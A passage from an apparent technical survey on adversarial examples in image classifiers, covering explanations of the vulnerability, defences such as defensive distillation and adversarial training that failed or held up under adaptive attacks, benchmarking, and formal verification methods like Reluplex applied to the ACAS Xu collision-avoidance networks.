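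The failures an attacker can cause depend on how they can change the input. Someone who can edit an image file has more options than someone who can only put up a poster, so any security claim has to specify the allowed changes. For images, researchers usually state a perturbation radius ε, the largest change they assume an attacker can make.

### Rival explanations

Adversarial examples may be defects of particular models, which better training might remove, or they may be a consequence of the data. If the cause is in the data, any model that learns to be as accurate as possible may acquire the same weakness.

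Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets, each extremely improbable, but spread so densely that every image has one nearby, much as every number has a fraction close to it. Goodfellow and colleagues instead found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers when they moved an image steadily in the direction of the gradient's signs. The pockets also don't explain why different models make the same mistake. When a deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong about an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the images altered to mislead it, so the mistakes don't average out as random quirks would.

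The linear explanation accounts for these results but not for some later measurements. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculates exactly where a network's output bends along a line between two images. An image and its altered version were not in the same linear region, and the output bent more often in the attack direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The measurements refute the strict version of that assumption, but a function with many bends can still rise fairly steadily, so adding up the effects of small changes may remain a good approximation.

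Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

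E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

The weighted sum from the CIFAR-10 example could be useful without being robust. If y · f(x) averages 0.1, the feature helps predict the label. But an attacker who can shift it by 0.24 brings the average down to −0.14, and the feature then points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a model for using every predictive pattern, including faint ones that people don't see or use.

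Their main experiment tests whether such patterns predict anything. They took CIFAR-10 training images and altered each one slightly so that a standard network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, they chose the wrong label by a fixed rule, so every visible pattern consistently indicated the wrong class. The new network still got 43.7% right.

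This is probably the strongest evidence about the cause. If the alterations had been meaningless noise that happened to disrupt one network, a second network could not have learned from them to recognise real photographs. The result also helps explain why attacks transfer between models, because separate models trained on similar data will learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested five network designs, and those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the most vulnerable to transferred attacks.

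Other researchers dispute how general this account is and what the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the patterns are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test, which is whether a model can learn good general representations of images from these patterns alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledged that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cited examples constructed by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new model learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights, and treats them as a separate kind of adversarial example.

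Work from 2025 and 2026 looks for the mechanism inside the network. A layer with 20 units can represent at most 20 features as mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more if the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It costs little on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, a later layer that reads feature j gets

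aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

The sum is called interference. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, with signs chosen so that every term in the sum pushes the same way. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear example, but inside the network.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Storing more features than units is called superposition. The networks generally became easier to attack as they stored more features, except that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Networks trained to resist attacks stored fewer features. For a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network. They think superposition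 may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but say their experiments establish only that it is one cause.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack on small artificial networks from the directions of the features. Attacks found by ordinary search had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. The share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature directions became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. The linear model for 3s and 7s supports the view that it isn't necessary, since that model had no hidden layer in which to pack features and still failed on 99% of the altered digits.

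The accounts based on data and on superposition may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that a network trained to resist attacks gives up its non-robust features, and so has fewer features to fit into the same space. In the experiments, the features that networks dropped had interfered with others more than the ones they kept. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question. Some theorists have argued that the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions makes adversarial examples unavoidable in certain settings, whatever features a model learns.

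## Defences that passed their tests and then failed (2016 to 2020)

Researchers began trying to prevent adversarial examples before agreeing on what causes them. By the end of 2015 they had defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to stop nearly every attack, but it kept that reputation for about eight months.

### Defensive distillation

The method concerns the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns the class scores z₁, …, z_N into probabilities that add up to 1:

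pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_N/T))

T is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to label every training image with probabilities. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% a 7, 40% a 1". The developer then trains a second network of the same shape on these softer labels, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before putting it into use.

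In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues expected the softer labels to prevent overconfidence and make the network's output change more slowly around each image. Their measurements seemed to confirm this. For 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average size of the gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰. They also took 100 test images each from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, and tried to make the network mistake every image for each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 input values. At temperature 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*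 that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

That same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explained why the attacks were failing. At temperature 100 the softmax divides every score by 100, and training offsets this by making the scores about 100 times larger. The sizes of the ten scores added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

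Once the temperature is back at 1, these large scores enter the softmax undivided. Suppose the right class leads a wrong one by 10 points in an ordinary network. The wrong class's probability is then about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, and a computer can calculate how a small change to the image would affect it. If the lead is 1,000 points, the probability is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient is then also zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

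Dividing all the scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing which score is highest. An attacker can therefore divide the scores, find an altered image that the network misclassifies, and use that image against the network at its normal temperature. Carlini and Wagner made this change and two minor ones to the attack from the original tests. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digit images against a distilled network, altering 36 pixels on average, and 86% of the time against an ordinary network. They did not consider the comparison entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

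A month later, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three stronger attacks, each of which succeeded against distilled networks on 100% of images. Distillation had a small effect. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average length of the change from 0.33 to 0.60, on a scale where moving one pixel value across its whole range counts as 1. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after the division by 100, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

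Testing 10,000 images instead of 100 would not have corrected the original result. The rounding affected almost every image, so the old attack would still have failed on nearly all of them.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

Distillation had removed the gradient that attackers used to find the model's errors, but it had not fixed the errors. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same flaw in most of the defences they examined from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

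A gradient describes the slope at a single point. A staircase rises as far as a ramp, but someone standing on a step feels level ground. In the same way, a network's output can be flat around almost every image even though its answer changes a short distance away. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which designers had produced this effect, and a way around each:

- Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful slope, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few levels. If the step leaves the image nearly unchanged, the attacker can run it as usual but treat it as doing nothing when computing the gradient.
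- Some alter each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Some pass the image through a very long chain of calculations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

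Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences, whose authors all claimed high robustness against attackers with full access to the parameters. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Under the new attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of these, 5% for one and 9% for another. The seventh, a defence for MNIST digits, kept 55%. The team calculated that the principle behind it offers no protection, but imperfections in the actual system made the ideal attack fail. The attacks stayed within the limit each paper had set on changes to the image, which for most of the defences was 0.031 per pixel value, or about 8 of 255 steps. Some authors had recommended combining their defence with another method, but these figures are for each defence alone.

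The designers could have noticed the problem in their own results. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. Access to the parameters should never make an attacker less successful. A larger perturbation radius should produce more failures, and with no limit on the changes, every attack should succeed, since the attacker can replace the whole picture. Random guessing within the radius should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. If a defence's test results violate any of these rules, the attack is not working properly and the robustness figure means little. Athalye and colleagues warn that the rules may not catch every case.

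### Adversarial training

The other two defences trained networks on adversarial examples. The more successful one, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

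min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

E is the average over training images x with labels y. The program alternates between the two parts. It first holds the parameters fixed and searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, taking several small steps along the gradient and returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them. The search finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust.

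The quality of the search for attacks matters a great deal. The other surviving defence saved computation by training its final network on one-step attacks and on stronger examples prepared using an earlier network. It kept only 15% accuracy, even though the attacks against it were limited to half the radius.

Adversarial training probably lasted because it does not depend on making attacks fail. Gradient attacks work normally on such a network and find errors on about half of the images. The published figures already counted those errors. Madry and colleagues had also run all the consistency checks that Athalye and colleagues later recommended. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses newer attacks, their network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, three points below the 2018 figure. An adversarially trained network can still have hidden gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a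 survey that comes with a testing tool, researchers later found them in some versions of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training.

Each step of the method's search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly eleven. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) gives this as the reason the method is hard to apply to larger models and datasets.

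It also lowers ordinary accuracy. Madry and colleagues' network classifies 87.14% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.78% for the undefended network on the same leaderboard, whose robust accuracy is 0%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The account of Ilyas and colleagues would predict such a loss, since a network that must resist attacks can no longer use the faint patterns that help ordinary networks guess correctly. Researchers disagree about whether better training could eventually remove the loss.

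### Thirteen more defences

After 2018, researchers who proposed a new defence were expected to test it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose developers had tried to do this, and got around all of them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to be fitted to its defence. Researchers have since had much the same experience with defences for language models.

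One ICLR 2020 defence on RobustBench's list had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under the leaderboard's standard attacks, but only 7.40% after someone ran two of those attacks for longer. A separate adaptive evaluation of another network with the same defence found 0.16% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is therefore always relative to the attacks that somebody tried. Goodfellow and Papernot's point about testing applies here too: a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. For a given set of test images and a given radius ε, this means

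certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

A new attack can lower the number on the right but never raise it. The statistical margin of 1.4 points for 10,000 images does not account for new attacks, because it measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

Publication also favours overestimates. An author who tests a new defence with a weak attack gets a higher robustness score than one who tests thoroughly, and readers can't easily tell which kind of test produced the score. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a critic has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can.

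### Standard attacks and a public leaderboard

Many researchers responded by improving the tests. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a package, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. Three of the attacks follow gradients and the fourth doesn't use them, so a defence that only hides its gradient is less likely to pass. Auto-ART reports that Croce and Hein applied the package to more than 50 defended models and found that many of the published figures were over ten points too high.

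*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. The leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. Anyone with a better attack can submit it, and the table shows the lowest known accuracy under attack next to the AutoAttack result. These rules partly address the objection that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because the 
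excluded defences are the types that most need such attacks, and the other entries can be corrected when someone submits one.

The results support the claim that the field has made progress. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 rose from 44.04%, for Madry and colleagues' network, to 73.71%, the top figure in April 2026. The network that reached 73.71% dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Its ordinary accuracy is also higher, at 93.68%, so it did not trade ordinary accuracy for robustness. The same table lists four published defences with robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%, which readers could hardly have predicted from the original papers.

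A standard test also helps weed out newer claims. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) proposes a training method that interferes with gradient attacks. On CIFAR-100, a small network trained this way kept 3.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly less than the 3.48% it kept after ordinary training. The method did better on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training.

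### Robust accuracy in 2026

Even some recent gains on the leaderboard have disappeared under adapted attacks. MeanSparse, an add-on for adversarially trained networks, removes small deviations of the network's internal values from their averages, which creates flat stretches like the steps of a staircase. Another add-on, a neural ODE block, passes the internal values through a differential equation. The table gives robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists.

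| Network | Without the add-on | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, neural ODE block on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100, MeanSparse on a 2023 network | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, the add-on seemed to help until someone adapted the attack to it, and the final figure is lower than the figure for the network alone. For MeanSparse, the adapted attack used the 2018 trick of substituting a simpler step when computing the gradient.

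Bunzel lists 62.12% as the best robust accuracy for ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, from a network that scores 78.80% on unaltered images. This is the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench, though not necessarily the highest anywhere. It was measured with AutoAttack on a network that uses MeanSparse, so it may well be two or three points too high.

If these numbers are right, the best CIFAR-10 network still gets about 26% of test images wrong when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps, compared with about 6% without an attack. Known attacks failed on the other 74%, but a better attack might succeed on some of them. The figures also don't cover other kinds of change. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection when attackers measure the size of a change differently. Auto-ART describes a later comparison of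 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing.

One small network on the CIFAR-10 list has a measured accuracy under attack of 32.64% and a certified accuracy of 32.24%. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which somebody has proved that no change within the radius alters the correct answer, so a better attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.4 points. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

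## The first proofs about neural networks and why they are expensive (2010 to 2017)

A certified accuracy figure requires a proof for each image it counts. For a network f, the verification question is:

for every input x in a set X, is f(x) outside a forbidden set B?

For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, X might contain every picture in which each value is within 2 steps of the original. B would contain every list of ten scores in which some other class scores at least as high as "truck".

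Most verification programs search for a counterexample, which is an input x in X with f(x) in B. If the program finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on it once. If the program shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. If it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it accepts as input. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" never reports anything as proved.

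### A network with two ReLUs

Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and a small network computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property to prove is that y is always below 1.5. The fastest method is to bound each term separately. ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1, and so is ReLU(−x), so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both terms to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

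Treating negative and positive x separately gives a better bound. If x is at most 0, the first term is 0 and the second is −x, so y = −x, which is at most 1. If x is at least 0, y = x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, which proves it is below 1.5.

Separate bounds are sound, but they are not complete, because they cannot settle this question however long the program runs. Case splitting makes the method complete. Once a case specifies which ReLUs are on (passing their input through) and which are off (giving zero), the network is a weighted sum. Every condition is then a linear equation or inequality, and standard linear programming can quickly determine whether any input satisfies them all.

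The difficulty is the number of cases. A ReLU is undecided if its input is positive for some members of X and negative for others. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them can produce up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. A computer checking a billion cases per second would need more than 10^73 years. In the small network, a single split decided both ReLUs, and a verifier is practical only if one split often decides several.

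### A robot arm in 2010

The first networks that researchers verified were tiny. In their 2010 paper *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella studied a network that predicts the position of the end of an industrial robot arm along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, the method worked only on networks with one hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units.

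The training set had 141 examples, all with positions within 0.35 metres of the centre, which Pulina and Tacchella considered the safe range. They estimated the network's accuracy by repeatedly training on 140 examples and predicting the remaining one. The typical error was 0.024 metres and the largest was 0.123. They then asked whether any acceptable combination of joint angles could make the network predict a position outside a given limit.

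Their network used a smooth S-shaped function, σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)), instead of ReLUs, so splitting into on and off cases would not have made it linear. Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes of width p. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so a box of height p/4 is tall enough to contain the curve over that width. Calculating with the boxes instead of the curve gives a range that always includes the network's true output. If every such range stays within the limit, the real network does too.

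If a range goes past the limit, the program gets a candidate counterexample and runs it through the real network. The candidate can be harmless, because the boxes cover more than the curve, and in that case the program narrows the boxes and tries again.

The network exceeded limits of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 metres, but after 11 rounds of narrowing the boxes, the program proved that it stays within 0.575 metres. Each query took at most 7 seconds. The error estimates would have suggested a narrower range, since adding the largest error to the limit on the training positions gives only about 0.47 metres.

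### Larger networks under extra assumptions

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) applied a verification tool to much larger networks, including VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The tool replaces the continuous region around an image with a finite grid of points and searches the grid, working through the network one layer at a time.

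A grid with steps of one pixel value would include every variant of the image, which is far too many to search. Huang and colleagues therefore used larger steps and changed only some of the values in a layer. They changed at most 150 of the 21,632 values in the first layer of a digit classifier, and up to 20,000 of about 3.2 million in the second layer of VGG16. VGG16 classified one street sign as a "bird house" after 6,346 changes, while the tool reported another sign as safe for all 20,000.

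They proved that the search finds every error in the region if its steps are "minimal", meaning so fine that any change of class along a step shows up at one of its ends. They also acknowledged that computing minimal steps is impractical. In their smallest experiment, a network with two inputs had to tell whether a point lay above or below a curve. The tool first checked nine points in a square region and missed an error, because all nine had the same class although part of the square belonged to the other. A finer search in the first hidden layer found the error.

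Selecting only some of the values leaves another gap. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that an adversarial example could change a unit the tool had treated as irrelevant. The misclassified images the tool finds are real, but its report that the second street sign is safe does not prove safety for every small change to that image.

### Reluplex

A common way to prove properties of ordinary software is to write the program and the property as one logical formula and give it to a general-purpose solver. Before *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), this approach had worked only for networks with fewer than ten neurons, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018). *Reluplex* presented a method that covers the whole continuous region and every ReLU.

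Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex gives every variable a trial value, then corrects one that is outside its limits, which may push another outside its own. It repeats this until all variables are within their limits or it can show that no such assignment exists. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

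Katz and colleagues demonstrate this with the equations of the two-ReLU network above. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. Since y must be at least 0.5, the program sets it to 0.5.
2. The outputs of the two ReLUs must add up to y, so the program raises the first one to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible, so the program raises its input to 0.5.
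4. That input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output is already 0, as it should be.

All the conditions now hold, so the program has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting into cases. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after five attempts to repair it. It also keeps recalculating the limits on each variable, since a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign doesn't need a split. In the experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

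Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple problems about networks with 300 ReLUs, allowing four hours for each. Two of the solvers solved none, two solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Gurobi was quick on problems that didn't require splitting into cases and ran out of time on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

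Katz and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete, but the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Their program used ordinary rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. They monitored the rounding error but said that monitoring it does not guarantee soundness.

### Why nobody has a fast method for every network

Reluplex often avoids checking most of the cases, but probably no complete method can do so for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete. This means that a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and that a fast method for finding solutions could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

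One of those problems, 3-SAT, is to decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", where each variable is either true or false, and all the clauses must hold at once. With 300 variables there are 2^300 combinations to consider, the same number as for 300 undecided ReLUs.

A ReLU network can represent such a formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not b" is 1 − b. The example clause fails only when a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0. Now consider

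ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

For that one combination the result is 1. For the other seven, the sum inside the brackets is 0 or less, so the result is 0. Subtracting the result from 1 therefore gives 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails. The network does this for every clause and adds up the answers, so with n clauses the output is n exactly when all of them hold. If a verifier proves that the output is always below n, the formula can't be true. Any counterexample is a combination that makes the formula true.

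This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts any number. If every variable is ½, the sum for every clause is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, the ReLU gives 0, and every formula appears to be true. The network therefore needs a further output for each input x:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x up to ½ and 1 − x above ½. It is zero only at 0 and 1, so requiring it to be zero means x must be 0 or 1.

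The corresponding part of Katz and colleagues' original proof does not exclude ½. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and fixed flaws in this part and in the argument that solutions are quick to check. They also showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In their proof, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, because once we know which ones are on, linear programming can do the rest. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved quickly even as the number of inputs grows.

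NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Unless every NP-complete problem has a fast method, any complete verifier will be very slow on some networks. Networks trained for ordinary tasks may not be among them, because training isn't designed to encode hard logical formulas, and 3-SAT solvers are often fast on formulas from practical applications. The theorem also doesn't rule out a fast verifier that is sound but sometimes returns no answer. But it gives no reason to expect trained networks to be easy to verify, so researchers have to find out by trying.

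Verification questions about ReLU networks are at least decidable, meaning an algorithm can always answer them eventually. Bollig shows that no algorithm can do this for a basic question about recurrent networks, which process sequences.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. The system had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together took less than 3 megabytes.

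Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses among the 45 networks using the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine settings. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and gives a score to each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

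The developers of the table-based system had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the rule of three would only show that failures occur in at most about two encounters per million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties as inequalities. In the third property, for example, X contains every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and approaching almost head-on, with both aircraft above certain speeds. The forbidden outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

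The table gives the total time for all the networks in each result. "Clear" is short for "clear of conflict".

| | Situation | Requirement | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time | 4.6 days for the 41 proofs |
| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 | 8 minutes; 23 hours |
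| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Advice is not "clear" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Advice is not "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Ran out of time on 1 | – |
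| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear" or "weak left" | False for 1 | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex was run on 171 pairs, each consisting of one property and one network. It proved the property for 130 pairs, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on 5.

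The networks are all the same size, yet the average time per network was 5 minutes for property 4 and 50 hours for property 6. One likely reason is the size of X, since a larger region generally leaves more ReLUs undecided. Property 4 covers a 300-foot range of distances and a narrow angle ahead, while property 6 covers a 50,000-foot range and most directions. Property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time, covers every direction and every distance up to 60,760 feet. Even for property 6, Reluplex needed only about 550,000 splits, far fewer than 2^300.

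Robustness tests show the effect of the region's size more directly. Katz and colleagues chose five inputs to one network and checked whether its advice stays the same within a given radius of each. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and 4 hours at 0.1. For another, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a point within 0.05 where the advice changes, but 10 minutes to prove that the advice stays the same within 0.025.

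They also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once. This requires two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the altered input, which doubles the number of ReLUs. They succeeded only with small networks.

Only some of the counterexamples revealed faults. Property 2 failed for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so after an earlier instruction to turn, "clear" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Property 2 was therefore stricter than it needed to be. The counterexample to property 8 did reveal a fault, because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

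Researchers still use these networks to compare verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used them this way.

### Why ACAS Xu had specifications

The inputs to the ACAS Xu networks are physical quantities with units. To specify that an aircraft should not get a "clear" when another is approaching head-on, an engineer can express "approaching head-on" as limits on a distance, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs have equally definite meanings. When a network's advice looked odd, the developers could also check it against the lookup table.

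Nobody can define "truck" by setting limits on pixel values, and Huang and colleagues describe this lack of a formal specification as the main difficulty in verifying image classifiers. Like most later researchers, they settled for verifying robustness, which means checking that the classifier gives the same label to every image within a small neighbourhood of a given photograph.

Goodfellow and Papernot identify two limits of this approach. Nobody can list all the images around which the answer should stay the same, because they include photographs not yet taken. The neighbourhoods are also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep them small so that people will agree that every image inside shows the same thing, but photographing a truck from a slightly different angle can produce pixel values far outside any such neighbourhood, even though the image still shows a truck.

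## Larger networks, tighter bounds and training for provability (2018 to 2026)

Reluplex took hours on some questions about networks with 300 ReLUs, while the second layer of VGG16 alone has about 3.2 million values. Since 2018, researchers have narrowed this gap in three ways. They compute fairly tight bounds quickly, they train networks on which those bounds stay tight, and they add random noise to a classifier's input, which allows a guarantee without analyzing the parameters.

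### Bound propagation

Bound propagation means computing, layer by layer, limits that a network's values cannot leave for a whole set of inputs. The simplest version keeps an interval for each value. If every input can move by at most r from its starting value, a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b can move by at most

r · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the interval with zero, and the next layer starts from the resulting intervals. The whole calculation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

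For a single weighted sum this limit is exact, because an attacker can reach it by choosing the sign of each change, as in the fast gradient sign method. From the second layer on, the intervals are usually too wide, because they treat values that depend on the same inputs as if they varied independently. This is why the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, got a limit of 2 when its true maximum is 1. In a deep network the excess grows with every layer.

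CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the shared inputs by putting each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the small network, l is −1 and u is 1 for both ReLUs, so the upper lines give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

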